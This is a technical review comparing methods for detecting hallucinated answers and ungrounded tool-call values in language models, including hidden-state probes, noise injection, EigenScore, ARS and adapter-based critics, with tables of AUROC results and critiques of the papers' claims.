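A different problem is that people may disagree about the right verdict on open-ended content. A user who asks for an email on some topic without dictating the subject line or text presumably expects the model to write both. The Critic flags them as ungrounded, but human judges might accept them. The Critic does allow new text when the task clearly calls for it, as in a summary. A developer could exempt an email's text field from checking and still check the recipient's address.

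The Critic also sometimes confuses an invented value with a wrong tool. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh argue that the base model's failures cause most of its mistakes and that it is more useful in practice than one would expect from its scores. They don't say how many errors fall into each category, so the argument rests on examples. A user would also need protection when the base model malfunctions.

More complicated calls were not generally harder to classify. For Qwen3-4B, the AUROC was 0.926 when a tool required one value and 0.978 when it required three or more.

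### Detecting faulty calls without an adapter

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to read the unedited final layer. The network's input combines the hidden state at the start of the tool's name, the average hidden state over the arguments (the values in the call) and the hidden state at the closing bracket. Its output is a single probability that the call is faulty, which doesn't distinguish a wrong tool from a wrong value or show which value is wrong.

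The paper also defines errors differently. It counts a call as hallucinated if the tool or arguments don't match a reference call, so a correctly guessed date would not count as hallucinated.

The table gives the probe's results, with precision and recall for hallucinated calls. The fourth column is the accuracy of a detector that never flags anything. The last column is the recall of a method that asks the model the same thing three times and checks whether the calls agree.

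| Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged | Recall from repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Healy and colleagues conclude that their probe has higher recall than sampling on all three models. That comparison uses the probe's average recall over sound and hallucinated calls. For hallucinated calls alone, the probe has higher recall only on Qwen-7B, where two-thirds of the calls it flags are sound. Sampling also had an accuracy of about 0.94 on every model, but the figures imply that its test data had a different share of hallucinations for two of them. The probe's clear advantage is that it needs only one run of the model.

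A better choice of layer and more training data might improve such a probe. Yeats and colleagues found that middle and late layers usually worked better than the last one, and that probes did better on models with 70 billion parameters than on those with about 8 billion. With about 35,000 examples from the same source that Healy and colleagues used, their probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98. But when they trained a probe to spot wrong values on one dataset and tested it on another, the AUROC was at best 0.70 to 0.75. An adapter could still help on unfamiliar data.

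Entropy can be more informative than it was in the Critic's tests. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) compared it with a linear probe on ordinary office, banking and travel tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.799 and the probe 0.621. The probe was at a disadvantage because it read the hidden state just before the call, when the model hadn't yet written any values. The errors were also broader, including wrong tools and unnecessary calls. Entropy may be high when a model chooses a tool but low when it fills in a missing date, so it could be useful for detecting one kind of error and useless for the other.

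Some tool-choice errors can be detected before the model writes anything. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged the hidden states from a few example requests for each tool, then measured how close a new request was to each average. The model was more likely to choose the wrong tool when the request was almost equally close to two averages. This signal had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 on three models. It needs no training, but it can't detect an invented date that the model hasn't written yet.

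For some tools, developers can prevent invented values instead of detecting them. Tzanis and Klontzas built agents that never generate text. Ordinary code extracts possible values from the request and the tool's description, and a model chooses among them or selects "not specified". If a required value is missing, the software asks the user for it. None of the 10,888 calls these agents made contained an invented value, although a few put a value from the request in the wrong field. The best agent filled in 97.0% of the stated values correctly, about the same as the best ordinary model at 97.2%. This approach suits a flight booking, where every value is a city, a date or an option from a list, but it can't write the text of an email.

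## Disturbing the hidden states and watching the answer

A detector can also disturb a model's hidden states at random, let the model answer again and check whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) added noise this way and raised AUROC in all 18 comparisons, by up to 6.7 points. A newer method, Answer-agreement Representation Shaping (ARS), uses disturbances only in training, so the finished detector needs just one answer. Both methods assume that an unstable answer is more likely to be wrong, so they have little basis for detecting a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

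### Why a guess changes more easily

Suppose a model is about to name a capital city, and its hidden state gives "Paris" a score of 5 and "Lyon" a score of 2. A disturbance that moves each score by at most 1 can't change which city scores higher. Now suppose the model is guessing and the scores are 3.1 and 3.0. If the disturbance moves each score by a separate random amount between −1 and 1, "Lyon" ends up with the higher score about 45% of the time.

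The simplest detector scores the original answer by the share of the disturbed model's answers that agree with it. If the software disturbs the model ten times and seven of the new answers agree, the score is 0.7, and a detector with a threshold of 0.8 would flag the original answer. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying probability of agreement the answer stability score. An estimate from ten answers is rough, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14.

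Liu and colleagues instead use answer entropy, the entropy of the shares of each distinct answer, as in the simplest version of semantic entropy. It also depends on how much the minority answers differ from each other. If seven of ten answers agree, the entropy is 0.61 when the other three all give the same alternative and 0.94 when they give three different ones.

### Wrong answers that don't change

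In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA-7B which team had won the most Stanley Cups and sampled its answer repeatedly. It named the Detroit Red Wings every time, but the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. They also asked for the name given to the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor, and it correctly answered "electors" every time. A score based only on agreement would be the same for both answers.

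Right answers can also be unstable. When asked who said "Have you no sense of decency?", the model correctly named Joseph Welch, but only five of its ten samples gave the same answer. Four named Joseph McCarthy, whom Welch was addressing, and one named Stalin.

Stability measures how far an answer is ahead of its alternatives. Repetition in training can put a correct answer far ahead, but it can do the same for a popular misconception. So stability is a good guide to truth only if most of a model's errors are guesses.

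Some confident errors also persist when the prompt changes. *HACK* compared the questions a model got wrong with high certainty under different natural prompts. For Mistral-7B on one question set, the lists for two prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random lists of its hallucinations. The model had answered all of these questions correctly under a plainer prompt, so the figures exclude misconceptions it holds under every prompt. Methods that withhold uncertain answers did much worse on the high-certainty errors than on hallucinations in general, while a linear probe did only slightly worse. Reading the hidden states may therefore catch some errors that checking for agreement misses.

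### EigenScore and clipping

Chen and colleagues compare the hidden states of the sampled answers instead of their words. They take the state of the last token of each answer at the middle layer and compute a covariance matrix with one row and one column per answer. Their EigenScore is

E = (1/K) Σ log λᵢ

where K is the number of answers, usually ten, and the λᵢ are the matrix's eigenvalues after adding 0.001 to each. If all the answers have the same hidden state, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are 0.001. The more the states differ, the more eigenvalues rise above that minimum.

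The Red Wings answers had one eigenvalue of 5.23 and nine of 0.001. The score is the mean of their base-10 logarithms, (0.72 − 27)/10 = −2.63. The correct "electors" answers also scored −2.63. When the model was asked who said "I will not go quietly into the night", its answers included Douglas MacArthur, Elvis Presley and Robin Williams. These answers scored −1.61, above the threshold of −1.74, so the detector flagged them.

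To catch more of the errors that a model repeats, Chen and colleagues also edit the hidden states while it answers. They noticed that many numbers in the penultimate layer were extremely large or small, and argued that these make the model overconfident. Their edit limits each number h to a normal range:

h ← min(max(h, h_min), h_max)

The limits cut off the highest and lowest 0.2% of this number's values across the last 3,000 stored tokens. If h_max is 4, a value of 9 becomes 4 and a value of 3 stays the same.

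In tests with two models and two datasets, clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.2 points, and it raised no score's AUROC by more than 1.8 points. Most of EigenScore's advantage came from comparing hidden states. For LLaMA-7B on questions about a passage, a measure of word overlap between answers had an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.793 for EigenScore without clipping and 0.804 with it. The standard EigenScore includes clipping, so it missed the Red Wings answer even with clipping.

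### Adding noise while the model answers

Ordinary sampling draws different tokens from the same probabilities. Liu and colleagues also change the probabilities by adding noise to the feed-forward activations in roughly the top third of the layers:

h ← h + ε

Each number in ε is random, between 0 and a maximum α. The researchers tried values of α from 0.01 to 0.11. They drew a new ε for each answer and used it for every token and every chosen layer. Separate noise in each layer partly cancels out in the residual stream. For Llama-3.2-3B on school maths problems, AUROC was 0.765 without noise, 0.802 with separate noise and 0.827 with shared noise.

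Adding the same vector throughout an answer is much like changing the constants in the network's feed-forward layers, so each answer comes from a slightly different network. The reasoning is Bayesian. Many slightly different networks would fit the training data about equally well, and if they give different answers to a question, the data probably didn't determine the answer. Sampling from one network doesn't directly measure how much answers differ between networks.

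Liu and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, using ten answers per question. Adding noise raised their detector's AUROC by 2.1 to 6.7 points on the maths problems, by 1.0 to 3.0 on multiple-choice questions about common sense, and by 0.02 to 1.9 on TriviaQA. They suggest that the effect of noise accumulates over the steps of a long solution. Noise also slightly improved other scores on TriviaQA, raising semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.757 to 0.772 and EigenScore's from 0.777 to 0.782.

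Without noise, AUROC levelled off as the researchers made token sampling more random. Adding noise at that point raised it further, so more random sampling alone didn't give the same benefit. The entropies from noise alone and from sampling alone had a correlation of 0.58, so they measure partly different things. Liu and colleagues didn't report separate results for wrong answers that ordinary sampling repeats every time, so their results don't show whether noise helps with cases like the Red Wings.

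Part of the gain depends on tuning. The main results use a separate α for each model and dataset, chosen on validation data. When the researchers used one relative noise level for Llama-3.2-3B on all three datasets, the gain on the maths problems fell from 6.2 to 3.4 points, but the gain on TriviaQA hardly changed.

The noise can also change the answer the user sees, because the final answer is the most common of the ten generated with noise. The noise didn't reduce accuracy in the reported tests, but switching off a random 1% of the feed-forward outputs lowered accuracy on the common-sense questions from 70.1% to 67.5%.

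### Learning from disturbances in advance

Zhang and colleagues designed ARS for reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before the answer. Once the model has written both, the software goes back to the hidden state h of the trace's last token and adds random noise δ:

h̃ = h + δ

The model then answers again from the same trace. In the main experiments, this happens six times per question, and each number in δ comes from a normal distribution. The same model judges whether each new answer means the same as the original and labels it "agrees" or "disagrees", so the labeling requires no human work or knowledge of the correct answer.

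The next step trains a small head, which is a single matrix G. It turns the hidden state u of an answer's last token into a shorter vector z = Gu with 512 numbers. Training pulls the original answer's z towards those of agreeing answers and pushes it away from those of disagreeing ones, with the loss

L = −log [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the original z and the z of one agreeing answer, and the sum runs over the similarities s⁻ to all the disagreeing answers. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

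In the earlier example, seven of ten answers agreed and three didn't. If τ is 0.5, s⁺ is 0.9 and each s⁻ is 0.5, the loss is 0.85. If training lowers each s⁻ to −0.1, the loss falls to 0.34. If all ten answers had agreed, there would be no s⁻ and the loss would be 0 whatever G was. As written, the loss therefore trains the head only on questions where some answers changed and others didn't.

After this training, an ordinary detector takes z as input. It can be a probe trained on labelled answers, in which case only this stage uses truth labels. Nothing disturbs the network when the detector is in use.

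Zhang and colleagues chose the end of the trace because noise in the middle would change the reasoning, while the words already written would weaken the effect of noise added after the answer has begun. Extending the noise to the last 1% or 2% of the trace's tokens worked slightly less well. Of the standard deviations tested, 1.75 worked best. At 2.45, Qwen3-8B answered an English question about chilli peppers in Chinese.

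It isn't clear how much of the answer the noise affects directly. In the paper's equations, only the output matrix uses the disturbed state, so the noise could change only the first token, and the rest of the answer would follow from that token. The Chinese answer fits this, since it starts with an out-of-place character and then continues sensibly. But a milder disturbance produced an answer that started with the same sentence as the original and then added more detail. If the model always picks the most probable next token, changing only the first token couldn't do that. The code may apply the noise a layer earlier, where it can affect later tokens directly.

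The researchers also tried disturbing the text of the trace. With a probe on TruthfulQA, deleting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.734 and masking them gave 0.792, compared with 0.837 for noise. Paraphrasing gave 0.494, but the researchers prompted the model to insert misleading information when paraphrasing, so this result is weak evidence about faithful paraphrases.

### What the head adds

The table compares detectors on the original hidden states and on the vectors from the head. Contrast-consistent search is Burns and colleagues' method for finding truth without labels. R1-Llama-8B is a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and TSV is the trained steering vector described earlier. All figures are AUROCs.

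| Model and dataset | Probe | Probe with ARS | Contrast-consistent search | Contrast-consistent search with ARS | TSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.787 | 0.837 | 0.669 | 0.866 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.866 | 0.916 | 0.592 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.779 | 0.899 | 0.580 | 0.904 | 0.832 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.670 | 0.782 | 0.556 | 0.787 | 0.631 |
| R1-Llama-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.694 | 0.770 | 0.596 | 0.809 | 0.695 |
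| R1-Llama-8B, TriviaQA | 0.488 | 0.875 | 0.640 | 0.889 | 0.857 |
| R1-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 0.726 | 0.776 | 0.533 | 0.747 | 0.783 |
| R1-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 0.689 | 0.800 | 0.544 | 0.864 | 0.632 |

The head improved both detectors in every row, usually by a lot. But these gains can't come from greater linear separability. The head is only a matrix, so a linear probe on z is a linear probe on u with different weights, as with an adapter placed immediately before the probe. The two-layer probe used here could also absorb G into its first layer. Any information a probe can use in z was already available in u, so the head must be making it easier to learn during training.

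TriviaQA with R1-Llama-8B is an extreme case. The ordinary probe was trained on more than 7,000 labelled answers but did no better than chance, while the probe with ARS scored 0.875. The original states must have contained the signal, so the ordinary probe's training evidently failed. A better-tuned probe might close much of the gap.

The results for contrast-consistent search are harder to interpret than the probe's, which makes them less reliable evidence. The original method needs no labels, but Zhang and colleagues describe training their version on pairs of positive and negative states with binary cross-entropy, which requires labels. They also score pairs in the test without explaining how they form them.

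Even those depend heavily on the settings. On TruthfulQA with Qwen3-8B, the researchers tried six values of τ. The probe with ARS scored between 0.730 and 0.837, and four of the six scores were below the ordinary probe's 0.787. The best value for the probe worked poorly for contrast-consistent search, whose AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.640. A user would need labelled validation data to choose τ well.

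The results also depend on which questions are used for testing. In the table, Qwen3-8B's probe with ARS leads TSV by 6.6 points on TruthfulQA and 15 points on MATH-500. When Zhang and colleagues randomly split the same datasets a second time, the leads were 1.8 and 2.4 points. The MATH-500 test set has only 125 problems, so large swings aren't surprising.

### Does better separation guarantee better detection?

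Zhang and colleagues support ARS with a proposition about the error of a probe that reads z:

error ≤ e + B(1 − η) + ε

The first term, e, is the lowest error possible for a detector that knows each answer's exact stability score and flags answers that score below a threshold. It is small if stability predicts truth well. η is the probability that an agreeing answer's z is at least as close to the original's as a disagreeing answer's, so 1 − η is the probability that the head places the disagreeing answer closer. B is a constant that is larger when many stability scores lie near the threshold, and ε allows for a probe that can't express the ideal rule exactly.

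The proof has a gap, because η describes where agreeing and disagreeing answers lie but not how many there are of each. Suppose two original answers have the same z. One is true and survives 90% of disturbances, and the other is false and survives 10%. In both cases, the agreeing answers always lie closer to the original than the disagreeing ones. Stability then predicts truth perfectly and η is 1, so the bound allows no error apart from ε. But any probe that reads z must give both the same score, so it gets one wrong.

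If every answer has its own z, this can't happen, but then some function of z matches the stability scores exactly, no matter how badly the head separates the answers. Either way, the proposition doesn't show that better separation improves detection, so the case for ARS depends on its experiments.

One of those experiments classified Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K using only how often each answer stayed the same when the hidden states were disturbed, and it was 80.7% accurate. That accuracy means little without the share of answers that were correct, which the paper doesn't report. If the model got 80% of the problems right, a detector that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate.

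### Extra answers in training or in use

| Method | Extra answers in training | Answers per question in use |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore with clipping | None | 10 |
| Noise injection | None | 10 |
| ARS | 6 per question | 1 |

Computing EigenScore and clipping the activations takes about 0.06 seconds per question, so almost all of the extra time is spent generating the answers. Adding noise also causes no noticeable delay. Each answer in a batch can have different noise, so a graphics processor can generate all ten answers in parallel.

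ARS moves this computation to training, which took 649 seconds for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA with an A100. Scoring the test set of about 200 answers then took 0.02 seconds, compared with 1,032 seconds for semantic entropy. The 0.02 seconds can only cover the detector, since the model still has to generate each trace and answer.

A developer could also measure stability directly, without a trained head, by disturbing the end of the trace when the model is in use. The model would rewrite only the answer, which is usually much shorter than the trace, so ten repeats could take far less compute than ten full samples. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for their 80.7% figure, but they didn't report an AUROC that would allow a comparison with ARS.

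## Whether the edit amplifies a signal or teaches a new skill

The trained head in ARS is only a matrix, so it can't add information to the hidden states. An adapter inside the network is less constrained. If a detector improves with an adapter, the adapter may have strengthened a signal the base model already had, or the labelled training may have built a new classifier inside the network. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh argue that the Latent Critic amplifies an existing signal. In their experiments, its adapted hidden states separate invented values from grounded ones very well, but most of the results would look the same if the adapter had learned the distinction from its labels.

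Whether the edit amplifies a signal or teaches a new skill affects which detector to choose. An edit that amplifies an existing signal should need few labels but can't help where the base model has no such signal. If the training instead builds a new classifier, a separate model that reads the finished text might detect hallucinations equally well without access to hidden states.

### What each explanation predicts

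If the adapter amplifies an existing signal, the base model's hidden states already differ slightly between a call with an invented date and a call with a date the user gave. A good enough classifier on the unedited states should then detect hallucinations nearly as well as the adapter, and the detector should work best on its own model's output.

If the adapter learns a new skill, training on the labels teaches the network to look for each value in the conversation, which the base network doesn't need to do while it writes. In that case, a different model trained on the same labels should do about as well from the text alone, and the adapter should also be able to learn labels unrelated to the base model's uncertainty.

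A mixture is also possible. Pretraining already teaches networks to compare passages, because texts often repeat names and dates. An adapter could create a new signal by applying this skill to a comparison the base network doesn't make when it writes a call.

A transformer computes its hidden states entirely from the tokens and its weights, so anything in the states that a reader couldn't work out from the text must come from the weights. The states quite likely hold such information about a birthday, since the weights determine whether the model has stored it. This is less likely for a flight date, because the conversation shows whether the user gave one.

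### Linear probes before and after the edit

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh took the hidden state of the last token in each tool call at layer 21, where a linear probe on the unedited Qwen3-4B worked best. They trained probes on 16,000 examples, with and without the adapter, and the table shows the AUROCs.

| Detector | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, unedited states | 0.782 | 0.616 |
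| Two-layer probe, unedited states | 0.808 | 0.678 |
| Linear probe, adapted states | 0.944 | 0.915 |
| Latent Critic's own verdict | 0.966 | 0.925 |

On the unedited states, the larger probe improved only modestly on the linear one, so the authors conclude that the problem lies in those states rather than in the probe. A linear probe on the edited states nearly matches the full Critic, which they take as strong evidence that the adapter reshapes an existing representation instead of memorising a complicated classifier.

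But training a network towards a label makes its states separable for that label, whatever they held before. The network chooses its next token by multiplying the last hidden state h by one weight vector per token. It prefers "ungrounded" to "ok" when

(u_ungrounded − u_ok)·h > 0

where the two u's are the weight vectors for those words. This is a flat boundary, so a network that has learned to write correct verdicts must have linearly separable states at the end, however complicated the computation below. The probe in the table reads an earlier layer and an earlier token, where separability isn't guaranteed. Still, the adapter processes the whole call before the verdict, and training rewards it for preparing the answer along the way.

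An adapter that learns a new comparison can appear to amplify an existing signal. In a toy example, let a be 1 if the user asked for a morning flight and −1 for an evening one, and let b describe the flight in the call in the same way. The call is wrong when a and b have opposite signs. No straight line separates the wrong pairs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), from the right ones, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. If the adapter learns to add the product ab as a third number, that number alone separates them and the AUROC rises to 1. The unedited state contained both values but did not record whether they matched.

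A two-layer probe could learn the product if it received both numbers. But in a real call, the user's request and the value in the call are at different tokens, and the probe reads only the last token of the call. The adapter can use attention to get information from all of these tokens. The small gain from the larger probe is therefore weak evidence about what the rest of the unedited states contain.

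The last token may also be a poor place to probe. Orgad and colleagues found that probes detected errors much better at the answer than at the end of the text. Probing the unedited states at the invented date might narrow the gap, as might a small attention network that takes every token's state as input.

Another reason for doubt is that, on unfamiliar tools, a simple text search detected invented values better than either probe on the base model's unedited hidden state at the end of the call. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested a detector that checks whether a value appears in the conversation. In distribution, 73.2% of grounded values did, but so did 51.1% of invented ones, since a model can take a word from one part of the conversation and put it in the wrong field. The detector's AUROC was 0.670 in distribution and 0.731 out of distribution.

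### Separation from layer 15, even at rank 4

The adapted states were no easier to separate than the base model's up to layer 14, but much easier from layer 15 onwards. This happened even with an adapter of rank 4, far below the Critic's usual 64. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh infer that the grounding signal occupies only a few dimensions, and that the adapter only needs to isolate and strengthen them.

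Adapters could easily encode a new classifier even at rank 4. In Qwen3-4B, rank-4 adapters on the four attention matrices of every layer contain about 2.9 million trainable parameters, and the nonlinear steps between layers let many small changes build on one another.

A low-dimensional result also doesn't imply a low-dimensional cause. The Critic's main verdicts fall into three classes, which a plane can separate. The final states could lie close to such a plane whether the adapter amplified a signal or learned a long chain of comparisons.

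The sudden change at layer 15 also fits both explanations. A signal already in the base model might first become usable there. But a network trained to compare a call with a conversation would also have to work out what the words mean first, which would probably take several layers. Measuring separability at each layer of the external judge would show whether a model trained only as a reader follows the same pattern.

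### Why confidence jumps at the field's name

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also added the Critic's trigger token at different points in the call, using 500 examples. The average probability of "ungrounded" was 19.5% before the call began, 16.3% after the tool's name, and 95.2% immediately after the name of the ungrounded field. In the flight booking, the Critic would become confident once the base model had written the field name "date" but not yet its value.

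They conclude that the signal appears in the hidden states when the model formulates the faulty field. But the visible text changes at that moment too. The call contains no error until then. Once the field's name is written, the base model has to fill the field, although the conversation contains no date. A careful reader of the unfinished call could become confident at the same point that the call will be wrong.

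The low early probabilities are weak evidence for either explanation, because training placed the trigger only after complete calls. Running the external judge on the same unfinished calls would be a useful comparison. It would also help to add the trigger after the names of grounded fields, to check that the Critic's confidence stays low when the user supplied the value.

### Copying a verdict from one call to another

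Activation patching means copying a hidden state from one run of a network into another to see what effect it has. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh ran the adapted network on an ungrounded call and saved the trigger token's hidden state at one layer. They then ran the network on a grounded call from a different conversation and replaced only the trigger token's state at that layer with the saved one.

Copying the state at a late enough layer changed the Critic's verdict to "ungrounded" in 96% of cases, although the text it was given was a sound call. Copying the state at layers 0 to 20 had almost no effect, and the probability of "ungrounded" stayed below 5%. The effect peaked at layer 32. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh call this strong causal evidence that the Critic classifies calls independently of surface text.

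The experiment shows that the trigger token carries the verdict in the later layers, but not where the verdict came from. After the last layer, the trigger token's state alone determines the next token, so copying it there must also copy the first word of the verdict. Similarly, in a network that classifies film reviews, copying the late-layer state from a negative review to a positive one would flip the classification, even though the network had computed that state from the negative review.

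To trace the source, researchers would have to patch earlier tokens. They could take two conversations that are identical except that the user gives a date in only one, and have the base model write the same call in both. They would then copy the unedited state at the date from one run to the other, and switch the adapter on only afterwards. If the verdict changed to match the copied state, that would show that the base model's states already encoded that the date was missing.

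### A model that only reads the transcript

The closest published test of the learning explanation is the external judge, which had the same labels, adapter rank and training settings as the Critic. Its AUROC was 4 to 5 points below the Critic's on calls by Qwen3-4B and about 2 points below on calls by xLAM, so text alone was enough for it to learn most of what the Critic can do.

The remaining gap could come from a signal specific to the model that wrote the call, or from differences between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B as readers. A separate copy of the Critic would reach the same verdict from the finished transcript, so the Critic differs from another fine-tuned reader only in that it started from the same weights as the writer.

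The Critic's trouble with very long calls isn't good evidence for a private signal either, because the judge also had trouble with them. The judge's AUROC was 0.803 on the longest tenth of Qwen3-4B's calls, compared with 0.894 to 0.968 across the four length groups. The 0.803 figure is very uncertain because it comes from a small number of calls.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison for factual and reasoning errors in a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. Among responses that hadn't stated an answer within 48 tokens, a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. A classifier based on the words in the prompt and those 48 tokens scored 0.641. A fine-tuned language model predicted correctness from the text better than that classifier did, and across different questions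 the hidden states no longer beat every text-based method. They still carried a signal when comparing two answers to the same question.

Writing the verdict in words doesn't show where its information came from either. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined methods in which one language model describes another's hidden states. The descriptions often reflected the describing model's own knowledge. The hidden states also contained enough information to reconstruct the original prompt, so the describing model could produce a correct description by recovering the prompt from them.

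### The case for amplification

The Critic's good transfer may support the amplification view. On unfamiliar tools, a linear probe on the unedited states lost 16.6 points of AUROC, while a probe on the adapted states lost 2.9. A classifier built from 16,000 examples might depend on their peculiarities and fail elsewhere. Good transfer would be less surprising if the adapter strengthened something the base model uses with every tool.

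However, the external judge lost only 3.1 points, which shows that its training was enough to produce good transfer without access to the writer's states. And the Critic for xLAM lost almost 28 points, so an adapter inside the writer doesn't reliably transfer well.

Low rank is a better argument for the mixed explanation. A small change to the weights can't easily supply everything needed to understand a conversation, a tool and a call, so most of that must already be in the network, even if the base model never used its reading ability to check its own calls.

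The smaller the edit, the stronger the evidence that it amplifies a signal the model already had. TSV adds the same vector to every answer, and Park and colleagues trained it with as few as 32 labels, which can't teach a model which of many common beliefs are false. O'Neill and colleagues' observer experiment also suggests an existing signal, because extra training on only correct story endings made contradictory endings easier to separate.

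How much the edit amplifies an existing signal rather than teaching a new skill seems to differ between tasks. A rough measure is the unedited probe's advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5, as a share of the adapted probe's advantage. In Obeso and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B's long factual answers, the unedited probe's AUROC was 0.854 and the adapted probe's was 0.894, so the share is 0.354/0.394, or 90%. For Qwen3-4B's tool calls, it is 64% in distribution and 28% out of distribution. AUROC doesn't measure information, and a better unedited probe would raise these shares. Still, "amplification" describes the factual results better than the Critic's performance on unfamiliar tools.

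### Reading text by other models

LoRA probes don't seem to depend on something that happens only when a model writes an answer itself, because they also work on other models' text. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own long answers, then tested it on the other models' answers. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. Training the probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers from Llama-3.1-8B instead of Mistral's own also changed the AUROC by no more than 0.02.

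Probes attached to larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the text, although their adapters also had more trainable parameters. All the probes did better on text written by smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state true facts that a smaller model reading the text can't recognise as true. These results are consistent with detection that depends on the reading model's knowledge, and they indicate that the probes use more than the writing model's internal uncertainty.

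They could still be using the reader's own uncertainty, which would work if models tend to be ignorant of the same things. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Masked by Consensus* how much such agreement can hide. They gave the same questions to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a particular model would answer correctly. They compared probes on that model's hidden states with probes on the other models'.

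On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so a signal that predicted one model's success also predicted the other's. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. For factual questions, a model's own states predicted its success better in all nine combinations of models and datasets.

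The advantage was small. In a version that also allowed a 32-billion-parameter model as a reader, it averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers for the three smaller models. It became reliable about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers, which fits the idea that the private signal comes from recalling facts. In maths, the models' own states gave no advantage even on these questions.

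These probes predicted an answer from a question, whereas Obeso and colleagues' probes were run on existing answers, but the same lesson applies. A drop of 0.02 to 0.04 on ordinary text doesn't rule out a larger private signal on facts that only the writer or only the reader knows. Nobody has reported the LoRA probes' results separately for such facts. We have less reason to expect a private signal for specification grounding, because all the evidence is in the conversation.

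### Ordinary fine-tuning as a control

A detector could also improve merely because the network was changed. Hu and colleagues provide the best control for this. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B to answer questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SQuAD, without a loss term for detecting hallucinations. In SQuAD, the answer is a phrase in a passage given to the model. They used LoRA and two of its variants, and tested linear probes and seven detectors that use only the model's answers or output probabilities.

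The table shows AUROCs before and after fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, before | Semantic entropy, after | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 0.815 | 0.853 | 0.809 | 0.864 |
| LLaMA, NQ-Open | 0.701 | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| LLaMA, SQuAD | 0.715 | 0.805 | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.865 |
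| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.767 | 0.772 | 0.760 | 0.727 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.667 | 0.753 | 0.736 | 0.741 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.879 | 0.867 | 0.868 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.705 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.728 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.683 | 0.744 | 0.781 | 0.745 |

Semantic entropy improved in every row of the table. Two other measures of agreement between sampled answers and two scores based on the answer's probability also improved on average across the three kinds of adapter. The largest average gain was 14.2 points, for an agreement measure on SQuAD with Qwen. Token entropy gave mixed results. The models' accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 6.1 points.

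Linear probes, by contrast, did better on TriviaQA and worse on NQ-Open, with mixed results on SQuAD. Some of the TriviaQA gains are tiny, such as 0.1 points for Mistral. The SQuAD results are less certain because the models got fewer than 10% of those questions wrong.

The gains in the output-based scores don't depend on using adapters. When Hu and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead, semantic entropy's AUROC rose by 5.4 to 14.2 points across the nine combinations. They tried only one training setup for each kind of fine-tuning, so the results don't show which is better for detection. They also didn't run linear probes on the fully fine-tuned models.

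Hu and colleagues link the gains to more uniform answers. If a model sometimes answers in a phrase and sometimes in a paragraph, its samples differ for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. To separate the effect of uniformity from that of shorter answers, they added examples of short answers to the original LLaMA model's prompt, without any training. On NQ-Open, the standard deviation of answer length rose from 5.0 to 9.0 tokens, and the average AUROC of three agreement scores fell from 0.727 to 0.709. On SQuAD, the standard deviation fell from 4.7 to 2.4 tokens, and semantic entropy's AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.767.

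This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the control used one model and answer length is only one aspect of uniformity. It does show that a detector can improve even when the model's internal record of its errors doesn't. Comparing the linear probes is a more direct way to study the hidden states.

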